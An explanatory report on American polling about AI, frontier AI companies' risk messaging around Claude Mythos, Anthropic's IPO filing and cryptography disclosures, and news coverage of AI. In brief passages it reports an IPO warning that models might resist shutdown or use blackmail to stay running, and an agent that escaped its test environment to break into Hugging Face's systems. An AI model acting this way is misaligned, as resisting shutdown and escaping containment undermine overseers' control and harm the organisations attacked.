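# Media coverage of frontier AI risks and the AI industry's difficulty in reassuring the public

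## What the public thinks of AI, and the terms the subject needs

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the leaders, with xAI and Meta also in the field. These companies want people to use and pay for AI, but several of their leaders also warn that future versions could be catastrophic. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

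In this report, existential risk means the risk that AI causes a permanent loss of human control or, in the extreme case, human extinction. Much of the argument over AI is instead about present harms, which are already occurring, such as fraud, discrimination, job loss or dangerous chatbot advice. Journalists report on both, and AI companies have to answer for both. Pollsters have studied opinion of AI mostly in the United States, where the public thinks worse of AI than it did five years ago.

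### How American opinion has moved

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, has asked much the same question since 2021: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published in August, gives the latest answers, from a June survey of 3,488 adults.

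| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly the whole rise in concern came in about eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that Pew worded its question differently in 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. That change cannot account for the jump, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys used identical wording. During those eight months, ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022, became widely known, the extinction statement appeared,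 and news about AI multiplied. Pew's figures do not separate the effects of these developments.

The national figure has hardly changed since 2023, but opinion has shifted within age groups. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same period. The samples for single age groups are small, so changes of a few points mean little, but shifts of 12 or 13 points are probably real.

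Other pollsters have found a different trend. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut asks whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% expected more harm, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so the balance shifted mainly because fewer people were undecided. Quinnipiac's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found 53% expecting more harm, little changed from March.

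In its yearly survey with Bentley University, Gallup found a third pattern, in which Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026. Nearly four in ten now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor. American opinion is worse than in 2021, but whether it is still worsening depends on the question, except among young adults, whose views worsened in both the Pew and Gallup surveys.

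### How the wording changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys to see how much the wording matters. Max Roser, the founder of the data publication Our World in Data, included only polls with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. As an example of how opt-in polls can mislead, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

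The biggest difference among the surveys is whether people may choose a middle answer. Pew allows one. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers another Pew survey, of 5,119 adults in February, which also allowed a middle answer on AI's impact on society over twenty years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania allows one too, and asks about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, and neither did an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, which The Pulse of NH describes in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

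In an NBC News poll that is not among Roser's five, interviewers read 1,000 registered voters a list of people, parties and other names and asked them to rate each from "very positive" to "very negative", with "neutral" in between (NBC News, 2026). Registered voters are a narrower group than all adults. Fortune (2026) reports that 26% rated AI positively and 46% negatively, and Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* adds that 27% were neutral.

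| Survey (all 2026) | Question | Positive | Middle | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| NBC News, February–March | Feelings towards AI | 26% | 27% | 46% |
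| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Good or harm in daily life | 34% | not offered | 53% |
| The Pulse of NH (ABC/Post/Ipsos), October | Good or bad for society | 42% | not offered | 57% |

Negative views outnumber positive ones in every row, as Roser also found, but the gap ranges from 15 points to 43. Someone who wants to show that Americans loathe AI can accurately cite Pew's ratio of more than five to one, and a company spokesperson can just as accurately cite the 42% who call AI good for society. The questions differ in more than whether they offer a middle answer, so the comparison is rough, but when people who would take that answer must choose a side, they seem to choose the positive at least as readily as the negative. Few are enthusiastic even then. In the Ipsos poll, 2% called AI "extremely good" for society and 17% "extremely bad".

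Pew's question also asks people to weigh excitement against concern, and many feel some of each. When Quinnipiac asked about the two separately in March, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least about 15% of Americans were both.

Wording matters most on existential risk. In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Roser fairly reads this as most Americans believing that the risk exists. It doesn't show that most think extinction is likely, because the question asks only what AI "could potentially" do, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something improbable. When Ipsos asked in October which outcomes carried a "high risk", 33% chose human extinction. That is a remarkable share, but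 far more people chose AI hacking into secure computer systems (73%), the loss of many jobs (65%) and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%). Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

Two polls that offered different answer options found almost the same share of people who think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of adults think so, while 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gottfried and colleagues found 63% for "too quickly". Their respondents could also answer "not sure", and 16% did. That option seems to have drawn people from "about right" (19%) and "too slowly"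 (2%) rather than from "too quickly".

Party makes some difference. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast, and in the Ipsos poll 51% of Republicans called AI good for society. Income matters at least as much. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 52% of people in households earning over $200,000 expected more good than harm from AI in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those earning under $50,000. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned about it (50%, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything), but they were also more hopeful about its effect on their own lives.

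### Rising use, falling opinion

More Americans are using AI, but their opinion of it has worsened. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that about a quarter use them every day. Pew changed the question between surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but Quinnipiac also found growth: 51% had used AI tools to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year before. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but 48% of them expect its effect on society to be negative, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

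Part of the explanation is that people judge AI's effect on themselves and on the country separately. In the Ipsos poll, 50% said that AI is good for them personally and 49% that it is bad, a much closer split than on its effect on society. Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet 69% of employed respondents had little or no worry that AI would make their own job obsolete.

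Surveys show that wider use of AI has not been enough to improve the country's opinion of it, which matters for any company that hopes familiarity will win people over. The surveys do not follow the same people from year to year, so they cannot show how using a chatbot affects a person's opinion.

### Other countries

Attitudes toward AI vary by country, so none of these findings describes the public in general. A 2026 Ipsos survey in 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Americans are more pessimistic than most about jobs and disinformation, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Pew Research Center (2023), in a summary it has since updated, likewise reports that concern is lower in many of 24 other countries than in the United States.

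Concern about AI seems to be linked to national wealth. Gallup's international study of September 2026 found that rich countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). The tension between use and opinion within the United States therefore has a parallel between countries. Such comparisons call for some caution, since online samples in poorer countries tend to over-represent educated city dwellers, who may be keener on new technology than their neighbours. *What does the public think about AI?*, a literature review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, concluded that Americans and Britons may lean towards concern, and warned against applying its findings to other parts of the world.

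### Terms for studying news and opinion

Polls show what people think of AI, but not how they came to think it. Few people have met an AI researcher, and almost nobody has first-hand experience of a system escaping human control, so news is an obvious place to look for the source of their views. Two ideas and two methods recur in research on how news influences opinion.

Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of news coverage an issue gets has on how important people think it is. The American scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in 1972, after finding that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked the issues of the 1968 election much as the local news media did. If newspapers ran stories about rogue AI agents every day for a month and only one paragraph about AI-assisted fraud, agenda-setting would probably lead more readers to name loss of control as the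 main problem with AI, even if no article had changed anyone's mind about how likely it was.

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, which suggests how to judge it. For example, two outlets covered the same NBC poll of 1,000 voters differently. Gizmodo reported it as people hating AI more than they hate ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, while Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026) led with the 57% who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The word "hate" suggests a public in revolt, while "wary" suggests one that might still be persuaded.

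Researchers study what newsrooms publish through content analysis, which means sorting many news items into categories by fixed rules and counting them. They might collect every article on AI in five newspapers over a year, have two people mark each one as mainly about extinction, jobs or fraud, and check how often the two agree. The counts can show whether coverage of extinction rose or fell, but not whether readers noticed or whether they believed what they read.

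A survey experiment tests how texts affect people's opinions by showing random groups different texts and comparing their answers. Half the participants might read an article on AI and extinction and half an article on a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, and then all rate how much each risk worries them. Because the groups are random, a difference between them larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. The weakness is that participants usually read one assigned article and answer minutes later, whereas in ordinary life people skip most stories about AI and see the rest over months, mixed in with everything else.

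## Why AI companies find it hard to explain what they are building

A lot of the news about AI risk starts with a company announcement, so the company decides what to disclose, to whom, and who should speak before any editor picks or frames the story. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in April 2026 that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI, Fortune reported. Better wording can solve only part of the problem, because the companies are selling a product they themselves call dangerous, their audiences have different worries, and some of what they know is too uncertain to describe clearly or too dangerous to publish.

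### Warning about a product and selling it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the public because of the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

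Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also said the model had the highest scores of any so far on a variety of coding tasks. The announcement could accurately be read as either a safety notice or an advertisement.

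Two weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing" with Claude Mythos. He compared the company to someone who builds a bomb, says he is about to drop it on you and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman also suggested that some people in technology use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in few hands, and promised that OpenAI would lean towards wider releases. He seems to have taken the $100 million figure from Anthropic, which makes the comparison unfair on that point, because it was the value of the use Anthropic was giving away.

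Soon afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it, as Fast Company pointed out. In late August OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The following week OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Within five months, Altman's company was giving much the same warning he had mocked and limiting access in much the same way.

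OpenAI's change of course is decent evidence that the danger was real, since a rival had every reason to keep calling it hype, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic's motive was. A carmaker that warns its brakes may fail is only admitting a fault, but an AI company that warns its model is a superb hacker is also describing a skill that customers want. Anthropic itself wrote that the abilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands are "invaluable" for finding and fixing flaws. The wording of such a warning therefore does little to show whether it is sincere or cynical.

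Outsiders had to judge from other evidence. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Specialists could examine the details of the patched flaws, which helped Anthropic's case. In October Anthropic widened access, letting qualified security professionals apply for its most capable models in three tiers. This was consistent with both the end of a temporary safety measure and a staged product launch.

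### One company, several audiences

AI companies' plans to sell shares have made the suspicion worse. The British politician Darren Jones wrote to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to call for a treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He wrote that the debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies go public, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

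Anthropic filed for its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. American law requires a company going public to tell investors what could go wrong, and investors can sue if it leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers tend to include everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic's list is still long, taking up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of the rocket company SpaceX, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

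In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that its models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to stay in operation, and that the damage from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. The same document also promoted the company, crediting Claude with "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It suggested that Anthropic's market could be worth about $40 trillion, the company's estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

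The filing describes every danger as a threat to the business because it is written for shareholders. Anthropic wrote that failing to keep its safety measures in step with its models could lead to accidents, regulation and reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business". It also listed possible accusations of "digital slavery" as a commercial risk, in case people come to believe that Claude is sentient, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Securities lawyers would find this normal, but people who read the same passages in a news story might not expect to see human extinction treated as a business risk.

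Critics disagreed about whether Anthropic's S-1 filing was too alarming or not alarming enough. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was playing the danger down "quite a lot" to sound normal, and objected that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. A passage quoted by IBTimes UK fits his complaint, because it attributes worries about existential risk to people "both within our organization" and outside it, leaving open whether the company shares them.

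Anthropic's advertising had a different tone. In February 2026 the company bought its first Super Bowl commercials, for an expected audience of 120 million. In the campaign's four comic films, a fictional chatbot interrupts people's questions about their health or their mothers with sponsored answers. Anthropic joked about the danger of advertising and promised that Claude would have none. "People want an AI they can trust," said Andrew Stirk, the company's head of brand marketing, in Creative Salon's *Claude Asks The Big Questions In Darkly Comedic Films*.

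By July Anthropic had brought people's fears about AI into its advertising. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company listed questions such as whether AI makes the world more dangerous, asked the public to send in more, and promised to report what it was doing about them. The television ad opened on a burning house, and a voice asked whether AI could be trusted over images of tombstones, someone asleep in the street and facial recognition software picking out faces in a crowd. According to Gioino's *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (2026), Altman wrote that he had taken the ad for satire. Anthropic's campaign website, *There’s hope in hard questions*, is gentler. On it, a substitute teacher named Kamille, whose chronic illness took six years to diagnose, asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker.

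The July announcement covers jobs, creative work, human relationships and AI in the wrong hands. It does not mention extinction or models that resist shutdown, both of which Anthropic described to investors in a filing three months later. The campaign also presents danger as a worry the public has raised with the company, whereas in the filing Anthropic describes the dangers itself. This does not amount to lying to either audience, but a viewer who later read the filing could reasonably feel that Anthropic had saved its frankest language for investors.

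Using a single tone for everybody would also have drawbacks. Gioino argues that Anthropic's warnings worked on engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who saw them as diligence. These audiences matter to the company, which in February was earning more than 80% of its revenue from business customers. Many of its staff would also notice if the warnings stopped, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was giving too little weight to risk. Consumers have mattered less commercially, but that may change. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* warned in the spring that the companies might regret neglecting consumers once they had to show shareholders growth every quarter.

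### Probabilities without a scenario

When company leaders do speak frankly about the worst outcomes, they often give a probability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AI had a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". He meant outcomes on the scale of destabilised societies, existential threats or severe misuse, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. A year later, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

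If a weather forecaster often gives a 25% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about a quarter of those days. Nobody can check Amodei's 25% chance of disaster that way, because there is only one future and there are no past cases to count. His number has to be a degree of belief. Roughly, it means that he would consider odds of three to one against disaster fair if such a bet could be settled.

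A degree of belief is still informative. It shows that Amodei takes the danger seriously but expects a good outcome, and people can compare it with what he or someone else believes next year. It can also guide policy, since even a 1% chance of everyone dying would justify spending a great deal on prevention. However, the number is not evidence that the belief is correct, and it doesn't help people know what to watch for.

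It also hides how much each outcome contributes to the total. Amodei's 25% could mean a 1% chance of extinction and a 24% chance of terrible misuse that humanity survives, or it could mean 15% and 10%. The first split would mainly justify better policing of criminals and hostile states, while the second would mainly justify doubts about building the technology at all. A listener cannot tell which is closer to Amodei's view.

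Experts' estimates differ partly because the experts are forecasting different things. One may mean extinction and another any permanent loss of human control. Their forecasts may cover this decade or this century. Some assume that companies and governments will carry on as they are, while others allow for the precautions people will take once they are frightened. This difference matters because a warning that leads people to take precautions makes the forecast less likely to come true.

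Experts who agree on all of that can still give very different estimates of the risk, because a disaster of this kind requires several steps to happen in turn, and their probabilities multiply. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each percentage after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Optimist | Middle view | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
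| Companies build AI that can outmatch people | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Its aims conflict with human interests | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| People fail to notice or correct this in time | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| The result is extinction or permanent loss of control | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All four happen | 1.6% | 10% | 31% |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by at most 40 percentage points on any step, but their totals differ by a factor of 19. If they published only the totals, their views would seem to have little in common. If they published the steps, each could ask why the other chose 30% or 70%, and outsiders might find that evidence could inform some of the estimates. For instance, researchers can test how often people catch a misbehaving model.

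*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial published in The Korea Times, notes that major reviews of the field, such as the International AI Safety Report, show no expert consensus that extinction is likely. This fairly corrects readers who take one executive's estimate as the scientific view. But the lack of consensus doesn't mean the risk is small, since experts would also lack consensus if they disagreed about whether it was 1% or 30%.

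The companies have written scenarios down, but in places where few people will look. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages and covers three routes to catastrophe: models with harmful aims working in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Even specialists need a guide to it, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a long blog post, is mostly about the first route alone. In September, Amodei did give the public a scenario with a timeframe, warning that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, Mint reported. People can check in a year whether he was right, which they can't do with a probability such as 25%.

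### Findings the companies cannot publish

Some dangers are specific, but the companies still can't describe them publicly. In 2026, cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, gave examples of dangers they could describe and dangers they couldn't. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them.

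Publishing the results let outsiders check them. As a cryptographer explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could release the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to confirm because, although a computer can check a formal proof, human experts still have to make sure that it proves the statement that matters.

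On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not disclose which systems were weak, their methods, or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to reveal and when.

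To a general reader the message sounds contradictory. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that a few days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had spoken of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a second statement, which the NSA signed with two other agencies, said the danger was not yet immediate and widespread. The statements are consistent because spies can copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it, and replacing the encryption takes years, so the work has to start well before anyone can break it. But that explanation takes several sentences, which makes it harder to convey than a warning about "weaknesses" in internet security.

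Gaps in an official account also invite others to fill them. Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet* noted that the statement from Anthropic and OpenAI came after weeks of speculation. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) said *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research, and that the NSA did not immediately respond to questions. The companies' statement did not mention such a request, but argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, citing Axios, described the general problem as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers.

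Outsiders can't test the claim, but they can look at what people who know the details are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic say they will move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information". Companies don't usually speed up a large engineering job by two years or more without a good reason. Everyone else has to rely on the companies' judgement of what is safe to reveal, and few people are inclined to. In Anthropic's own survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

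### Results far from everyday use

AI companies also have successes that anyone can verify, but the most impressive of them mean little to most people. Anyone with the code can confirm that Anthropic's attack weakens HAWK, but few people have heard of HAWK, and the attack didn't make any everyday task easier. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that some recent results in mathematics come with a proof that a computer can check, so outsiders don't have to rely as much on a company's word. Most people would still struggle to say what such a proof establishes or why it matters.

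The AI that people see is a chatbot. Around the time OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that their security tools were too powerful for general release, a Fast Company columnist received a promotional email from ChatGPT suggesting the chatbot be used to write "a kind text" asking to reschedule a meeting. The columnist did not find this revolutionary, and said the same of meeting summaries and tools that draw the user as a superhero. People who know AI only through uses like these have little reason to believe that the same industry can endanger the world's computer systems or find new ways to attack cryptography.

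Restricting the strongest models widens this gap, since ordinary users can't try the abilities that companies warn about. When the news does cover advanced mathematics, it may present it as a threat. AFP's report in Khaleej Times linked the models' success on difficult mathematical problems to fears that they could crack the codes that protect everyday life online. Fast Company suggested that companies talk about results between these extremes, such as early detection of cancer, faster drug development and the protein research at Google DeepMind that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. These are easier to care about than signature schemes and formal proofs, but most people can't try them either.

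### Chief executives as the main speakers

A chief executive, who also raises the company's money and wants its products to sell, usually explains all this to the public. Paul Argenti, who teaches corporate communication at Dartmouth College, told Axios that "tech people have never been great communicators". He thought Google and Microsoft had an advantage over the frontier AI companies because their communications were more "savvy", and recalled an early Google advertisement in which a father writes messages to his daughter. Axios contrasted this with Amodei, who repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" right after his company unveiled Mythos.

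Fast Company's columnist thought the executives were trying to "out-warn each other", and asked readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone with a talk on how it might destroy attention spans. Executives also find it hard to change their tone later. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Altman asked the public to lower the temperature of the debate. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* called the violence terrifying and wrong, but asked who had raised the temperature.

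A deeper problem is that listeners can explain away whatever these speakers say. They can dismiss Amodei's warnings as a way to promote the power of his product and his reassurances as a way to protect its sales. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he answered the charge that he exaggerates to help his business. He said that some of his claims "can be verified now", while others depend on the future, and that Anthropic was "calling it as best we can". This is a reasonable answer for claims that can be checked, such as those about the security flaws that Mythos found, but it can't help with the worst risks, which nobody can verify until it is too late.

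Amodei argues for speaking about the dangers anyway, because people need to know about them in order to deal with them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "we must face the situation squarely and without illusions", but he also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. In an August 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted, he denied that warnings were the main cause of public distrust and rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign" as the cure. He wrote that promising AI will cure cancer has become a cliché, and that "actually curing cancer" would work.

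Most of his critics don't ask for silence. Fast Company's columnist agreed that companies should not suppress the dangers, but objected that they express too much worry relative to hope. Silence would be worse, because hospitals and water companies can't prepare for cyberattacks that nobody has told them to expect. Anthropic also couldn't have kept quiet for long once it decided to sell shares. If it had advertised only cheerful uses of Claude in 2026, reporters would still have found the 93 pages of risks in October, and would have had good reason to ask why customers had not heard about them sooner.

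## How newsrooms choose AI stories and which risks they report

AI companies decide what to announce, but editors decide which announcements become news, and they also look for stories that no company wanted to tell. Newsrooms have few reporters who know AI well, and those reporters work to deadlines, so they favour events that readers will recognise as important and that someone can confirm the same day. Researchers who sorted thousands of articles by the risks they describe found that, up to late 2024, reporting on AI's dangers was mostly about misuse and effects on work and the economy, and only a small share was about extinction. People in the technology industry nonetheless often complain that newsroom habits produce a press obsessed with killer robots.

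### What makes an AI story news

Journalism scholars use the term "news values" for the qualities that lead editors to pick one event over another. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed a dozen, including surprise, bad news and the involvement of powerful people. Later scholars added conflict.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, had nearly all of these. Musk accused the company of betraying its founding mission, and OpenAI replied that he wanted to set it back while he built up his own struggling AI company, xAI. A commentary reposted in *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* (2026) drew on 104 articles about the case from major American newspapers. Reporters followed the trial day by day, called Musk and Altman "titans" and wrote at length about their personalities. One expert told *The Washington Post* to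 expect something like the Hindenburg airship landing on the Titanic. The commentary gives examples but no counts, so we can't tell from it how much of the coverage was about the feud. A feud is easier to write about every day for weeks than the question of who should control a company that calls its own technology dangerous, though that question affects far more people.

News values also favour sudden harms over slow ones. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers is news the same day. If a bank's software rejects black applicants slightly more often than white applicants with the same finances, it does so every working day, and no single day is an obvious time to report it. The story usually has to wait for a published investigation or a court case.

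On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an online library where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent (a program that pursues a goal with little human direction) had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it, according to Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*. Doglu summarises research by CARMA, a firm that analyses news coverage for corporate clients, which found that the episode began as a cybersecurity story and grew into a wider one about AI systems operating beyond human control.

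### Companies and campaigners as sources

Reporters could not inspect OpenAI's test environment or its models, so they depended on OpenAI and Hugging Face for the basic facts. The companies presented the matter as a "security incident" that they would address in partnership. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, thought they seemed to suggest that the model was to blame, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Many headlines also warned that the machines had gone rogue. In AI Now Institute's *AI race with China risks ‘a race to the bottom’, expert warns*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called this the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem.

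"An AI escaped from its test" and "OpenAI failed to contain its AI" can both accurately describe the same event, but the first puts the blame on the software and the second puts it on the company. Khlaaf has a point about responsibility, since OpenAI built the model and chose how to test it. But the model's behaviour also matters, because it found a weakness and used it to reach the internet, and an environment that fails to hold one model is unlikely to hold a more capable one. A good article would have covered both the company's responsibility and the model's behaviour, though a headline usually has room for only one of them.

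Sources can also give a story to one outlet before the others, as an "exclusive". The reporter gets a story competitors don't have, and the source can usually expect more prominent coverage, which often appears before critics have had time to study the material. Both companies and campaigners do this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more regulation of AI, lists two *Washington Post* exclusives within a month on its website. In August 2026 the newspaper reported that AI policy groups were asking President Trump to investigate OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and in September it published the first account of the group's own proposals for governing AI.

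Grants also influence which AI stories newsrooms choose. The Pulitzer Center (2025), an American non-profit that funds journalism, asked experts about gaps in AI reporting to guide its own programme. Its stated goals included understanding the "central messages" that people need to hear about accountability and AI's social and economic effects. Grants pay for slow investigations that few newsrooms could afford, and they probably correct some of the bias towards sudden events. But a funder with messages in mind also helps decide which risks reporters investigate.

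### Publishers with a stake in the story

Many news organisations are suing the AI companies they cover. *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (Pramas, 2026) explains why Pramas's organisation, the Boston Institute for Nonprofit Journalism, joined 59 other publishers in suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs control more than 500 American news outlets and accuse the two companies of using their articles to build language models without permission or payment. *The New York Times*, which also reports on OpenAI, has been suing the same companies on the same grounds for about three years.

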